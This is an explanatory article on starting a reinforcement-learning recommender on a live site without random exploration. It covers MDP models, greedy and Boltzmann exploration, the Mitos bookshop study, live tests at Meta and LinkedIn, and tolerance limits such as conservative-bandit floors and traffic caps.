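# Starting a reinforcement-learning recommender on a live site without random exploration

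## How a sequential recommender learns, and what exploration means

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a website shows to each visitor, such as books in a shop, articles on a news site or films on a streaming service. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, guided by a numerical score after each choice. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) identifies two features that distinguish it from other kinds of learning. The program has to discover good actions by trying them, and an action can affect later scores as well as the present one. Both features fit a shop, because it does not know in advance which suggestion will please a customer, and one purchase often leads to another. But on a live site every trial involves a real customer, and a program that has learned nothing yet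 begins by suggesting items more or less at random.

### The bookshop as a Markov decision process

An online bookshop might suggest one book each time a customer adds a book to the basket. The usual mathematical model for choosing these suggestions is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts.

The state, s, is what the shop knows about the situation when it makes a suggestion. In *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, Shani, Heckerman and Brafman (2005) describe a system of this kind that they built for the Israeli online bookstore Mitos. Its state is the last few books the customer chose, in order. The action, a, is suggesting one particular book. The reward is a number that scores the result. Here it is the profit on whatever the customer adds next, or zero if the customer adds nothing. R(s, a) is the average reward for suggesting a in state s. The transition is the step to the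 next state, s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after that suggestion. The customer may take the suggested book, pick a different one or buy nothing more, and each response leads to a different next state.

"Markov" means that, given the present state and action, older history makes no further difference to what happens next. The state therefore has to hold everything from the past that matters. This favours long histories, but longer histories multiply the number of possible states. A shop with 15,000 titles has more than three trillion possible sequences of three books, almost all of which will never occur. Later systems face the same trade-off. In *RecoMind* (2025), a recommender for web-scale platforms, a longer look-back window takes in more of the user's history but enlarges the set of states exponentially.

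A policy is a rule that gives the probability of recommending each item in each customer situation; π(a | s) is the probability of recommending book a in state s. To compare policies, the shop needs a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The standard method is discounting, which multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a profit of €4 one step later counts as €3.60. Shani and colleagues say they use discounting mostly for mathematical convenience.

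The value of a state under a policy, Vπ(s), is the average discounted total of rewards from that state onwards if the shop follows the policy. It obeys a relation known as the Bellman equation:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · [ R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · Vπ(s′) ]

In words, the value of being here equals the expected profit on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever the customer goes next, averaged over the books the policy might suggest. For the best possible policy, the average over books gives way to a maximum:

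V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

The quantity inside the last pair of brackets, written Q(s, a), is the value of one suggestion in one state. A shop that knew Q for every book would only have to show the book with the highest Q.

### Why the less likely sale can be the better suggestion

Suppose a customer has just added a detective novel, and the shop is choosing between *Harbour*, a stand-alone thriller, and *Volume One*, which has a sequel. Each book earns €4. To keep the sums short, suppose also that the customer either takes the suggestion or leaves. Customers accept *Harbour* 30% of the time and *Volume One* 25% of the time. After *Harbour* the shop has one more suggestion to make, which sells 10% of the time, so that next state is worth €0.40. After *Volume One* it can offer the sequel, which half of the customers take, and the next state is worth €2.00. With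 γ = 0.9:

Q(*Harbour*) = 0.30 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.30 × 0.40 ≈ 1.31

Q(*Volume One*) = 0.25 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 2.00 = 1.45

*Volume One* is the better recommendation, although the customer is less likely to buy it. If the policy chose between the two books by coin toss, the state's value would be about 1.38. The result depends on how much the shop values future rewards, and *Harbour* is better when the discount factor is below about 0.53.

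Shani and colleagues make the same point with an electronics shop that can suggest a video recorder, with a 60% chance of success, or a video camera, with a 50% chance. The camera may be the better choice because camera owners go on to buy accessories. In their bookshop data, they also found that readers of Roger Zelazny, a science-fiction novelist who drew heavily on myth, often went on to buy books of Greek or Hindu mythology, but buyers of mythology did not appear to move on to Zelazny. A system that ignored the order of purchases would miss this pattern.

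### The one-step case, and plain prediction

If suggestions don't affect which situation comes next, the problem reduces to a contextual bandit. The name comes from the puzzle of a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "bandits", with unknown payouts, and the "context" is whatever the gambler can see before choosing. The shop still sees a state, makes a suggestion and collects a reward, but it treats each suggestion as a separate event. In the example, it would compare 0.30 × 4 = 1.20 with 0.25 × 4 = 1.00 and show *Harbour*.

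With this simplification, the shop needs to learn only how well each book does in each situation and can ignore transitions. The approach has also worked commercially. Sutton and Barto describe how Li, Chu, Langford and Schapire used a contextual bandit to choose the featured story on Yahoo's front page, and raised the click rate by 12.5% over a bandit that ignored who was visiting. Sutton and Barto also report an objection from Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh at Adobe, that a bandit in effect treats every visit as coming from a new person. It might offer a discount on a car on the first visit and again on the next, whereas a sequential policy could begin with the financing and save the discount for later. Whether a bandit or a sequential policy suits a site better seems to be an empirical question. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Search, Recommendation, and Online Advertising* (Zhao,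 Xia and colleagues, 2018) lists two advantages of reinforcement learning for recommenders: it keeps updating from users' responses, and it aims at long-term reward, so it can pick out items that bring little reward at once but a good deal later. A site with few such items has little to gain from modelling the transitions.

Predicting the next purchase is a different task again. Many recommenders simply show the items a customer is most likely to buy, but the customer may have bought those without a suggestion. Suppose 20 in 100 customers would buy a certain bestseller unprompted and 21 would buy it after a suggestion, while for an obscure novel the figures are 2 and 8. A predictor would suggest the bestseller and gain the shop one extra sale per 100 customers, whereas suggesting the novel would gain six.

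A record of purchases contains the right answer to every prediction of what a customer will buy. But a recommender gets feedback only on the book it showed, with no record of how the same customer would have responded to another.

### A learner that stays wrong for ever

Because of this gap in the feedback, the recommender must choose between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means showing the item with the highest current estimate. Exploration means recommending items whose effect is uncertain to learn about them, while accepting a lower expected reward now. A learner that only exploits is called "greedy", and it can fail permanently.

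Suppose a shop can recommend either of two new cookbooks, one on bread and one on soup, with equal profits and no later sales to consider. Customers would accept the bread book 30% of the time and the soup book 20% of the time, but the shop doesn't know either rate. It shows each book once, then always shows the one with the higher average acceptance rate so far, tossing a coin when the rates tie.

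With probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, the customer who sees the bread book declines it and the customer who sees the soup book accepts. The averages are then 0 for bread and 1 for soup. As more customers come, the soup average drifts down towards 0.2, but it can never reach 0, so the shop never shows the bread book again. Its estimate for bread stays at 0, based on one customer, even as its estimate for soup becomes very accurate.

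The shop can also settle on the worse book if both customers decline, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. It then keeps tossing a coin to choose which book to show until one of them sells. Soup sells first with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4, which adds 0.56 × 0.4 ≈ 0.22 to the probability of settling on the worse book. In total, this happens in at least 36% of cases, and from then on the shop loses about ten sales per hundred customers.

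These numbers suit the argument, and *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives a much milder case, in which the greedy learner has at least a 1% chance of missing the best option and an 81% chance of losing nothing after its opening trials. But the greedy rule did badly on a broader test. Sutton and Barto ran it on 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten options each, and it found the best option in only about a third of them. Its average reward levelled off near 1 per step, when about 1.55 was possible. A few more opening trials don't remove the danger. One exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) is to prove that, after a fixed number of trials of each option, the chance of permanent failure is still at least proportional to the gap between the options.

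Customers who browse and try things on their own may not explore enough. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a stylised model with two options, where each customer makes several choices in a row, sees all earlier results and experiments only for personal benefit. Every problem of this kind has a positive probability of permanent failure, because each customer stops experimenting sooner than would be best for later customers.

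There are exceptions, and *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies them. For problems with a finite set of possible reward patterns, the greedy learner succeeds in the long run exactly when learning the true average of any worse option is enough to show that it is worse. The cookbooks fail this test, because a 20% acceptance rate for soup is compatible with any rate for bread. If the shop knew that the two rates add up to 50%, it could work out that bread's rate is 30%, and the greedy learner would recover. The greedy learner also does well when rewards follow a simple linear formula and customers differ enough, because their differences are enough to make the shop show many different books. Under looser assumptions about the formula, it fails on almost all problems, even with varied customers. A shop can rarely be sure which of these conditions hold,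 so most systems explore on purpose.

### Two standard rules for exploring

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest rule. With probability 1 − ε the shop shows the book with the highest estimated value, and with probability ε it draws a book at random from all n candidates. The book with the highest estimate therefore appears with probability 1 − ε + ε/n, and each other book with probability ε/n.

For the customer with the detective novel, suppose the shop's estimates are 1.45 for *Volume One*, 1.31 for *Harbour* and 0.50 for a gardening manual. With ε = 0.1, the shop shows *Volume One* 93.3% of the time and each of the others 3.3% of the time. By its own estimates, this costs about 4 cents per suggestion compared with always showing the favourite. Most of that cost comes from the gardening manual, because the shop shows it as often as *Harbour* despite the manual's much lower estimate.

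Boltzmann choice, also called softmax, grades the probabilities by estimated value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b) / τ)

The sum runs over all candidate books b, and τ, the "temperature", sets the amount of randomness. As *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) explains, a temperature of zero gives the greedy rule, and an infinite one gives a uniform random draw. With τ = 0.5, the three exponentials are exp(2.90) ≈ 18.2, exp(2.62) ≈ 13.7 and exp(1.00) ≈ 2.7. They add up to about 34.6, so the shop shows *Volume One* 52% of the time, *Harbour* 40% and the gardening manual 8%, at an estimated cost of 13 cents per suggestion. At τ = 0.1, the shares become 80%, 20% and less than one in ten thousand, and the cost falls to about 3 cents. When the shop explores at this lower temperature, it nearly always shows *Harbour*, the close rival.

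Much of the Boltzmann rule's appeal is that its temperature adjusts exploration smoothly, and *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) still describes the rule as widespread. But neither rule accounts for how much evidence the shop has about each book, so *MaxInfoRL* (2024) classes both as undirected. A book that three customers have seen and a book that thirty thousand have seen get the same chance of being shown if their averages are equal. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) proves that, under the basic Boltzmann rule, any schedule that moves the temperature steadily in one direction either spends too long on inferior options or can miss the best one. Other rules fix this by giving each book's estimate a bonus that shrinks as evidence about the book accumulates.

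### Where the randomness comes from, and what a shop already has

Both rules start by recommending at random because the system has no information yet, not because they include a special opening phase. If every estimate is equal, the Boltzmann formula gives each of 15,000 titles a probability of 1 in 15,000, and so does epsilon-greedy when it breaks ties at random. Suggestions become sensible only as customers' responses make the estimates differ, which takes a great many customers because there are so many titles and states.

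But few shops start with no information. Most keep a log of what customers saw and did on the site. In the bookshop, one line of the log might hold the books already in the basket, the book the shop suggested and what the customer did next. Some sites also store the propensity, the probability with which the policy in use at the time chose the item it showed. Even a shop that has never recommended anything has a record of purchases. These records cover only what past customers happened to see and do. The question is whether they can replace the initial random exploration and, if not, what else can.

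## Why a site owner refuses a random start

Purchase records matter because it is hard to persuade a shop owner to deploy an untrained learner. Shani and colleagues write that standard reinforcement learning takes a long time to converge and behaves randomly at first. "No commercial site will deploy a system with such behavior," they write. They later add that a commercial shop is unlikely to show irrelevant recommendations for a long period while it waits for the best policy to emerge.

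The argument that a site owner will refuse a random start has four premises. A learner with no data begins by suggesting items at random. It needs a long time to get past that stage. Random suggestions lose sales and drive customers away. And because the customers are real people, the shop can't replay a bad month with a better policy, as a programmer can restart a game. Each premise is only partly true. The conclusion is also a prediction about what owners will do, and Shani and colleagues offer no survey of owners to support it. They do describe one owner's behaviour, which fits the argument only loosely.

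### What the owner of Mitos allowed

The researchers wanted to show recommendations to some Mitos customers, chosen at random, and none to the others. The owner refused because customers would not have had a uniform experience of the site. But the same owner let the researchers remove the recommender for everybody for a week and divide customers at random between two different recommenders. The owner seems to have objected to the shop being visibly different for different people.

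Average profit per visit was 17% lower in the week without recommendations than in the week with them. This is only a crude estimate of the recommendations' value because it compares two consecutive weeks. The week without them began on 19 March 2003, a day before the invasion of Iraq, which may have affected how Israelis shopped. Shani and colleagues say they cannot rule out seasonal effects or special events. Still, the owner agreed to a week of worse service, which is surprising if site owners refuse a random start because it makes the service worse.

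### Only a system without data starts at random

A shop with purchase records can use them to give the learner sensible estimates before launch. Shani and colleagues did this at Mitos to avoid a random start.

Preparation can't cover books that are added later, though. The Mitos system could not recommend a new title until customers had begun to buy it without a recommendation. After the first such purchase, it set the title's probability in that situation to 0.9 times that of the most likely next purchase, so it recommended new titles quite often. The system was in effect exploring, because it relied on a generous estimate from one sale.

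Large platforms face the same problem on a larger scale. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes systems at Google's scale that receive millions of new items a day. A site like that always has items with almost no data, however good its logs are.

### How long the random stage lasts

Shani and colleagues explain that to be sure of reaching the best policy, the system has to see often enough how customers respond to every recommendation in every state. By their figures, this would mean testing about 15,000 titles in each of 89,221 states at Mitos. The states represented customers' last three purchases and included only sequences that occurred in the data. About 900 customers a day put something in the basket, 1.97 items each on average, and the site showed three suggestions each time.

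Showings per day: 900 × 1.97 × 3 ≈ 5,319

Pairs of state and title: 89,221 × 15,000 ≈ 1.34 billion

Time to show every title once in every state: 1.34 billion / 5,319 ≈ 252,000 days, or about 690 years

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that customers turn up in each state exactly as often as the shop needs them and allows only one showing per pair, from which the shop learns very little. If 2% of customers would buy one book when it is suggested and 3% would buy another, the shop needs about 3,800 showings of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

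The total depends heavily on how much the shop tries to learn separately. The table varies the task but keeps the showings at 5,319 a day. The rows with 300 groups show a hypothetical case in which the shop sorts its books into 300 kinds.

| What the shop tries | Combinations | One showing each | 3,800 showings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every title after every observed sequence of three purchases | 1.34 billion | 690 years | 2.6 million years |
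| Every title, given only the last purchase | 253 million | 130 years | 495,000 years |
| Only titles that customers had already bought next after the same three purchases | 350,000 | 66 days | 680 years |
| Every kind of book, given the kind last bought | 90,000 | 17 days | 176 years |
| Every title, ignoring the basket | 15,000 | 3 days | 29 years |
| Every kind of book, ignoring the basket | 300 | 81 minutes | 7 months |

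The 66-day row is based on the observation that, after a given sequence of three purchases, customers bought an average of only 3.92 different titles. Restricting trials to those titles makes the task manageable, but it excludes any title that customers had not already chosen on their own.

Grouping avoids that restriction, because a response to one thriller then counts as evidence about all thrillers. In *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System*, Guo, Naeff and colleagues (2023) sorted short videos at Meta into a few hundred topics and explored topics instead of single videos. But with grouping, the shop learns that a customer likes thrillers without learning which thriller to show. At Meta, a separate prediction model, already trained on users' behaviour, scored the individual videos.

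Customers can be grouped as well. *Optimal Sequential Recommendations* (2025) analyses a model in which one user per cluster tries an item and, if that user likes it, the system recommends it to the rest of the cluster. If 900 customers fell into 30 equal groups, each trial would benefit the other 29 customers in the group without their having to take part. The model assumes that users like a random item half the time, which is more often than a bookshop's customers would.

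The premise about slowness has other weaknesses. A learner doesn't need 3,800 showings of every poor book, since it can drop the obvious failures early. It also becomes less random before it converges. Its suggestions for common baskets and popular books improve first, and the shop could earn decent money from them long before the learner found the best policy for a rare sequence of three purchases. The 690-year figure is also for a small shop. A site that showed a billion suggestions a day would get through the same 1.34 billion combinations in under two days, though it would also have far more items and situations to learn about. For a shop the size of Mitos, learning title by title from nothing is still not feasible.

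### What random suggestions do to customers

The most direct evidence on harm comes from an experiment with an invented film-streaming service. Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, asked over 600 people to find a film they would like to watch. Participants could save films to a shortlist, and a panel of five recommendations changed as the shortlist did. The researchers divided participants into six groups, in which zero to five of the recommendations were picked at random. They used random films to find the worst harm that exploration could do. After choosing a film, each participant rated the experience.

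Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, the research team's own account, says people reported no significant loss of relevance, helpfulness or transparency with one or two random slots. With many random slots, all three ratings fell significantly, and the account describes a fairly sharp threshold. Kim (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, places the damage where random items make up more than about 60% of the list, a threshold that would equal three slots out of five.

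Clicks and additions to the shortlist followed the same pattern. They changed little with a few random slots and dropped sharply with more. A launch with every slot random corresponds to the worst of the six conditions, so customers would dislike it and respond less. Because the recommender learns from those responses, the random stage would last longer than a simple count of showings suggests.

The reassuring half of the result needs more caution. Each of the six conditions had roughly a hundred people. A comparison between groups of that size will usually fail to detect a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, and a difference that small could still cost a shop a meaningful share of its profit. Participants also did the task only once, with a fictional service, so they had no subscription to cancel and no money at stake. The study didn't measure how people behave after a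 month of odd suggestions. Shani and colleagues mention that customers who seldom follow the recommendations may, over time, start to ignore the panel altogether, which would reduce its benefit to zero, but their model leaves this effect out.

Other work suggests that clicks understate the harm. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, 2024) links tolerating unwanted recommendations to wasted effort, lower trust and less activity. This link doesn't prove that the recommendations caused the decline, since people who are losing interest in a site may also find more of its suggestions unwelcome. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) reports that when a system pushes unfamiliar items, users with short histories consistently reach saturation earlier than others, a difference hidden by an average over all users. If the same is true of random suggestions, they would do the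 most harm to newcomers, who have the least reason to stay.

Some of the harm may arise because most systems mix exploratory items in with the real recommendations without labelling them. Kim asked 94 paid online workers to choose films with two interfaces, one that mixed the two kinds together and one that put the exploratory films in a separate, labelled list. People left significantly more feedback on exploratory films when these were labelled. They also rated the labelled version higher for trust, satisfaction, novelty, diversity and transparency. This too was a short task with paid participants, and a labelled list may lose its appeal over repeated visits, but it is easy for a shop to try.

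The hardest premise to dismiss is that the loss is irreversible. A shop can put up with a lost sale, but a customer who leaves may never come back. Engineers at the Chinese internet company Tencent have called losing users to exploration unacceptable. Finding out whether a small amount of exploration really drives people away would take weeks of testing on live sites.

### Why an ordinary test makes exploration look useless

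Site owners usually test a change with an A/B test, which shows the new version to a randomly chosen group of customers and the old version to a control group. This test is biased when the change is exploration, because both groups normally get their recommendations from one model trained on everyone's data. The control group therefore benefits from what the model learns from the uncertain suggestions, even though only the test group receives them.

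Suppose exploration on a video site lowers the test group's plays by 1%, but what the model learns from it raises plays by 1.5% for everyone who uses the improved model, including the control group. Compared with no exploration at all, plays rise by 0.5% in the test group and 1.5% in the control group. Because the test group has about 1% fewer plays than the control group, an owner who trusted that comparison would turn exploration off, even though it raised plays in both groups.

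Guo and colleagues set out to remove this bias in a five-week test at Meta. Their exploration rule adds a bonus to each topic's predicted score:

bonus = γ · √( ln N / Nₐ )

N is the number of recommendations the user has received, Nₐ is how many of them were on topic a, and γ sets how strongly the system explores. In their example, a user has clicked 99 of 100 football videos and one of three romantic ones. With γ = 1, football scores 0.99 + 0.22 = 1.21 and romance scores 0.33 + 1.24 = 1.58, so the system shows another romantic video. With γ = 0.5, the scores are 1.10 and 0.95, so it shows a football video. The owner can therefore control how much the system explores by setting γ.

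For the first three weeks, both groups shared one prediction model. Plays rose in the test group, but the gain began to fade as the control group caught up, which the researchers had expected. For the next two weeks, they trained a separate model for each group on that group's own data, and the gain grew again. They estimated the overall effect at about 0.5% more plays. By the end, test users rewatched videos more often than control users and skipped them about as often.

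Half a per cent is small, but on a platform with over a billion users it adds up to many plays. No parallel group was still sharing its data during the second phase, so something else that changed between the phases could explain part of the recovery. The number of plays is also a weak measure of whether people were satisfied.

Separate models do not always stop the benefit of exploration from leaking to the control group. If the test group's clicks make an unknown video popular, the control group's recommender may start recommending it too. A stricter test divides the catalogue along with the users. Each group sees its own random share of the items, and only one group's recommender explores, so the good items it discovers stay within that group. However, all these users choose from a smaller catalogue until the test ends, which can take a long time because a larger stock of good items builds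 up slowly.

A recent test at LinkedIn came closer to the owner's real worries because it measured both money and departures. *BanditLP* (Nguyen, Zelditch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides each week which marketing emails to send to which members. It explores by Thompson sampling, which means that for each prediction it draws a random value from the range consistent with the evidence, then acts as if that value were true. An email with plenty of data gets almost the same score every time, while one with little data sometimes gets a high score and is sent. An optimiser then picks the emails within fixed rules, which include a cap on expected unsubscriptions and a maximum number of emails per member.

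The control group used the same type of prediction models and the same optimiser, but without the random draws. Both systems started from models trained on earlier logs, and during the seven-week test each updated only on data from its own members.

| Measure | Change with exploration | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +3.08% | +0.17% to +5.99% |
| Conversion rate | −0.01% | −0.26% to +0.23% |
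| Unsubscription rate | −1.51% | −2.25% to −0.72% |

The revenue gain is barely distinguishable from zero, and revenue per member is erratic, with many zeros and a few very large values. The evidence is stronger that members who received the exploratory emails were slightly less likely to unsubscribe, which bears directly on the owner's fear of losing customers for good. The conversion rate, which an impatient owner would check first, showed no detectable change. Nguyen and colleagues interpret these results as a trade between short-term and long-term gains, which is plausible, though seven weeks is a fairly short time for judging long-term gains.

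Simulations also show the drawback of never exploring. In one, the starting data came from a policy that had only recommended the top 30% of items. The version without exploration stopped improving early because its data contained no evidence of better items outside that range.

### The exploration that owners accept

None of these live tests began with an untrained policy. Meta and LinkedIn added a small amount of exploration to recommenders that already worked, so the results don't answer the objection to a fully random launch. But they are evidence against the broader claim that owners refuse to experiment on customers at all.

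Google, for example, sets aside a fixed amount of traffic for exploring new items and separately limits the total loss from doing so, according to Wang and colleagues. Within that traffic, new items compete only with one another. The aim is to make as many of them as possible "discoverable", which means that the main recommender has learned enough about an item to recommend it at least a minimum number of times on its own.

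Giving every new item the same number of showings would waste many of them, because some items would have become popular anyway and others never will. The system therefore predicts how many showings each item needs. Likely successes get just enough, and borderline items get the maximum allowed. Unlikely ones get a number that depends on how users have responded so far, in case the prediction is wrong. The system is running in production, but Wang and colleagues report no comparison with and without exploration and no figures for user engagement. The work is therefore better evidence that a large company is willing to use showings for exploration than that the benefits justify doing so.

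Before launch, the team at LinkedIn measures how much the exploring system's choices overlap with those the same model would make without exploring, and adjusts the randomness until the overlap is high enough. It continues to monitor the overlap after each update. Some banks have gone further and made offers to customers at random to gather data.

Even Mitos explored, drawing the second and third of its three suggestions by the Boltzmann rule. The first was always the best one by the model's estimate. So the owner who ruled out a random split of customers was still running a recommender with some randomness in two-thirds of its suggestions. That is more than the 60% at which Kim places the damage, but the two figures aren't really comparable, because the Boltzmann rule favours books with high estimates and the film experiment used purely random picks.

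A rough calculation with the Mitos figures suggests how much randomness an owner might accept. If random suggestions sell no more than an empty panel and do no lasting harm, and if the recommendations caused the entire 17% difference, a random launch would cost 17% of profit for as long as it lasted. One week would cost about a third of a per cent of a year's profit, and the owner did agree to a week without recommendations. Making one panel in twenty random all year would cost about 0.9%. But with an untrained learner that works title by title, the random phase has no set end, and at Mitos it could have cost 17% of profit for years.

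The claim that no commercial site will deploy a recommender that starts at random holds up best when the losses are open-ended. Owners refuse a random start when nobody can tell them how much they will lose or for how long, but many accept a small amount of exploration if they have set a limit on the loss in advance.

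## What a tolerance limit is

A tolerance limit is a bound that a site owner sets on how much a learning system may harm or change the site. "At most 5%" is incomplete because it could mean 5% of this year's profit, 5% of today's profit, 5% of customers, or one recommendation in twenty. A launch that stays within one of these limits can far exceed another.

### Floors on total reward

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company, Zonlex, that wants to try new content on its landing page. Zonlex needs cash for its daily operations, so at no point can it afford to have lost more than 10% of its usual revenue. They write this as a floor under the running total:

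r₁ + … + r_t ≥ (1 − α) · (b₁ + … + b_t), for every step t

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards the site receives, and b₁, b₂ and so on are what the baseline policy would have earned at the same steps. The baseline policy is whatever the site already does, which may be recommending nothing. α is the largest fraction the owner is willing to lose, so for Zonlex α = 0.1.

The left side minus the right side is the budget, the amount the system can still lose without breaking the limit. Each time the site uses the baseline policy, the budget grows by α times the baseline's reward. If a shop earns €10,000 a day with the baseline policy and sets α at 0.05, its budget grows by €500 each day it uses that policy.

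The owner can't observe what the baseline would have earned from a customer who saw something else, so it has to be estimated from past results or a control group. Past results are riskier for a seasonal business, because a shop that took its baseline from October could earn much less in December than the baseline would have and still appear to be above the floor.

Wu and colleagues' main guarantees concern a slightly different floor, which replaces each reward with its average. The guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the owner picks. The two floors can give different results early on. Suppose the old and new policies both sell a book with 30% of their suggestions. The new policy meets the floor on average reward because it is as good as the old one, but there is a 2.8% chance that its first ten suggestions sell nothing. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution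 to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) requires the reward actually received to meet the floor with certainty, for cases such as a start-up in debt that cannot risk missing its basic earnings. This guarantee needs a default option with a known return, such as a bank deposit. A bookshop has no such option, because sales from even its usual recommender vary from day to day.

Checking at every step may also be stricter than owners need. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) suppose a manager looks at the results every few days, so the floor has to hold only at steps T, 2T, 3T and so on. The system can fall below the floor between checks as long as it recovers by the next one. This works only if the timing of the checks is roughly known in advance. If the owner may look at any moment, the system has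 to stay above the floor all the time.

### A floor for a single policy

A floor on total reward applies to the whole record, so good weeks in the past can pay for a bad policy now. An owner about to replace one policy with another may prefer to judge the new one alone. Let V(π) be the average reward that policy π would earn from the site's customers, and π_b the baseline policy. The limit is then:

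Probability( the shop launches a policy with V(π) < (1 − α) · V(π_b) ) ≤ δ

The limit includes a probability because the shop can only estimate V(π) from limited data. To meet the limit, the shop launches a policy only if a deliberately low estimate of its value is above the floor.

Even then, δ = 0.05 can be a weaker guarantee than it seems, because it limits mistakes as a share of attempts rather than launches. Suppose the shop goes through this procedure 100 times and launches ten policies, four of which are below the floor. It has made a mistake in 4% of its attempts, which is within the limit, but in 40% of its launches. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) uses the stricter count, measuring violations among the candidates that a method selects. Its target is 5%, and a method can select nothing when the evidence is too uncertain.

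### Caps on traffic, slots and change

An owner can limit the loss indirectly by limiting how much the system is allowed to do. The simplest way is to show the new policy to only a share q of customers. If rewards can't be negative and the other customers are unaffected, the site keeps on average at least 1 − q of its baseline reward, even if the new policy earns nothing. A 5% traffic cap therefore limits the expected loss to 5% of the baseline reward, without any estimate of how good the policy is. Wu and colleagues consider this option for Zonlex, with a test on 10% of traffic. They object that when the best two options are close, a small test may take too long to tell them apart, and a company that stops early gives up the possible improvement.

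How the site picks the share affects how many customers get the new policy and how often. If each visit has a 1% chance of getting it, a customer who visits 50 times a year has about a 40% chance of getting it at least once that year. If the site instead picks 1% of customers and keeps the same group, those customers get the new policy on every visit and the other 99% never do.

A slot cap limits exploration to m of the k recommendations on a page. Mitos used one when it reserved the first of its three suggestions for the best book. All customers take part in the exploration, but each still gets some ordinary recommendations. Shani and colleagues also describe a limit on the quality of each suggestion, though they didn't use it at Mitos. Under this limit, the system may show only items whose estimated value is within ε of the best, with ε set by the site's operators. For the customer with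 the detective novel, ε = €0.20 would allow *Harbour* at €1.31 beside *Volume One* at €1.45, and exclude the gardening manual at €0.50. They point out that the system may never find the best policy this way, because a good book with an unlucky start can stay outside the cutoff forever, as the bread cookbook did.

The owner can also cap the distance between the new policy's choices and the baseline's. One common measure is the total variation distance:

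D(s) = ½ · Σₐ | π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) |

This distance is the share of probability that the new policy has moved from some items to others. Suppose the baseline shows *Volume One* 90% of the time and *Harbour* 10%, so that a suggestion is worth about €1.44 by the shop's estimates. One new policy shows them 80% and 20% of the time, and another keeps *Volume One* at 90% but gives *Harbour*'s 10% to the gardening manual. Both are at a distance of 0.1 from the baseline. The first costs 1.4 cents per suggestion and the second 8.1 cents, or 5.6% of the baseline's value, so capping the distance at 0.1 does not guarantee that the loss stays within 5%. The cap does guarantee that the expected reward of a single suggestion falls by no more than 0.1 times the gap between the best and the worst item. Over a series of suggestions the losses can add up, because customers who see different books end up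 in different states. The overlap check that LinkedIn's email team runs before launch is also a limit of this kind.

### The conditions at Mitos

Shani and colleagues expected owners to resist experiments that would degrade a site's performance or its "look-and-feel". The owner of Mitos demanded the same experience for every customer, so the test removed recommendations for everyone for a week. If the recommendations were responsible for the full 17% difference in profit, splitting the customers would have cost about 8.5% of that week's profit, half as much as the test that was run. It would also have left about 3,150 customers without recommendations instead of 6,300. A rule that cumulative profit could fall no more than 5% below normal would have allowed the week without recommendations only after three ordinary weeks.

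The researchers also withheld exact profits and customer numbers at the owner's request, so outsiders can see the loss only as a percentage and can't tell whether it was a large sum for the owner.

Response time was another limit. Shani and colleagues write that no reasonable site administrator would use a recommender with a noticeable delay. Their system looked up lists it had prepared in advance and could produce 250 recommendations a second from the full catalogue, against 23 for the purely predictive model they compared it with. To avoid extra computation while customers waited, the site's administrator updated the model by hand every two or three weeks instead of after every suggestion, so the system could repeat a mistake for weeks before learning from it.

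### How a site can meet its limit and still do damage

Suppose a site with a million customers gives 1% of them a policy that earns nothing. The site still earns 99% of its baseline reward, which passes a floor set 5% below baseline, while 10,000 people get a useless service. It could do the same to 50,000 people and still just pass. Applying the floor to the test group separately would reveal the problem immediately. Du and colleagues mention a stricter version by Khezeli and Bitar, in which the expected reward must stay above the baseline's at every step. This stops the site from offsetting one customer's loss with gains elsewhere, but it also rules out items the site isn't already fairly sure about, which are the ones it most needs to explore.

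A monthly check has a similar weakness. The shop that earns €10,000 a day expects €300,000 in a 30-day month, so a floor 5% below that allows it to lose €15,000. It can earn nothing for a whole day and still finish the month with 96.7% of the expected income. Checking the running total at every step prevents this only early on. A day with no income would breach the floor on the first day, but not after 19 ordinary days, when the total would be €190,000 against an expected €200,000, exactly 95%. After a full year of ordinary days, the shop could earn nothing for 19 days in a row without breaching the floor.

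An owner who couldn't survive one very bad day needs a separate daily limit, which has to be looser than the monthly one. If the shop's daily profit normally has a standard deviation of 10% of its average, a daily floor at 95% of average would raise a false alarm on about three ordinary days in ten, while a floor at 75% would do so on fewer than one in a hundred. Comparing the new policy with a control group on the same day removes the part of this variation that affects both groups. *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, by Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, describes a near-real-time check that covers only the first 24 hours of a test, to catch major problems before the slower, fuller results arrive.

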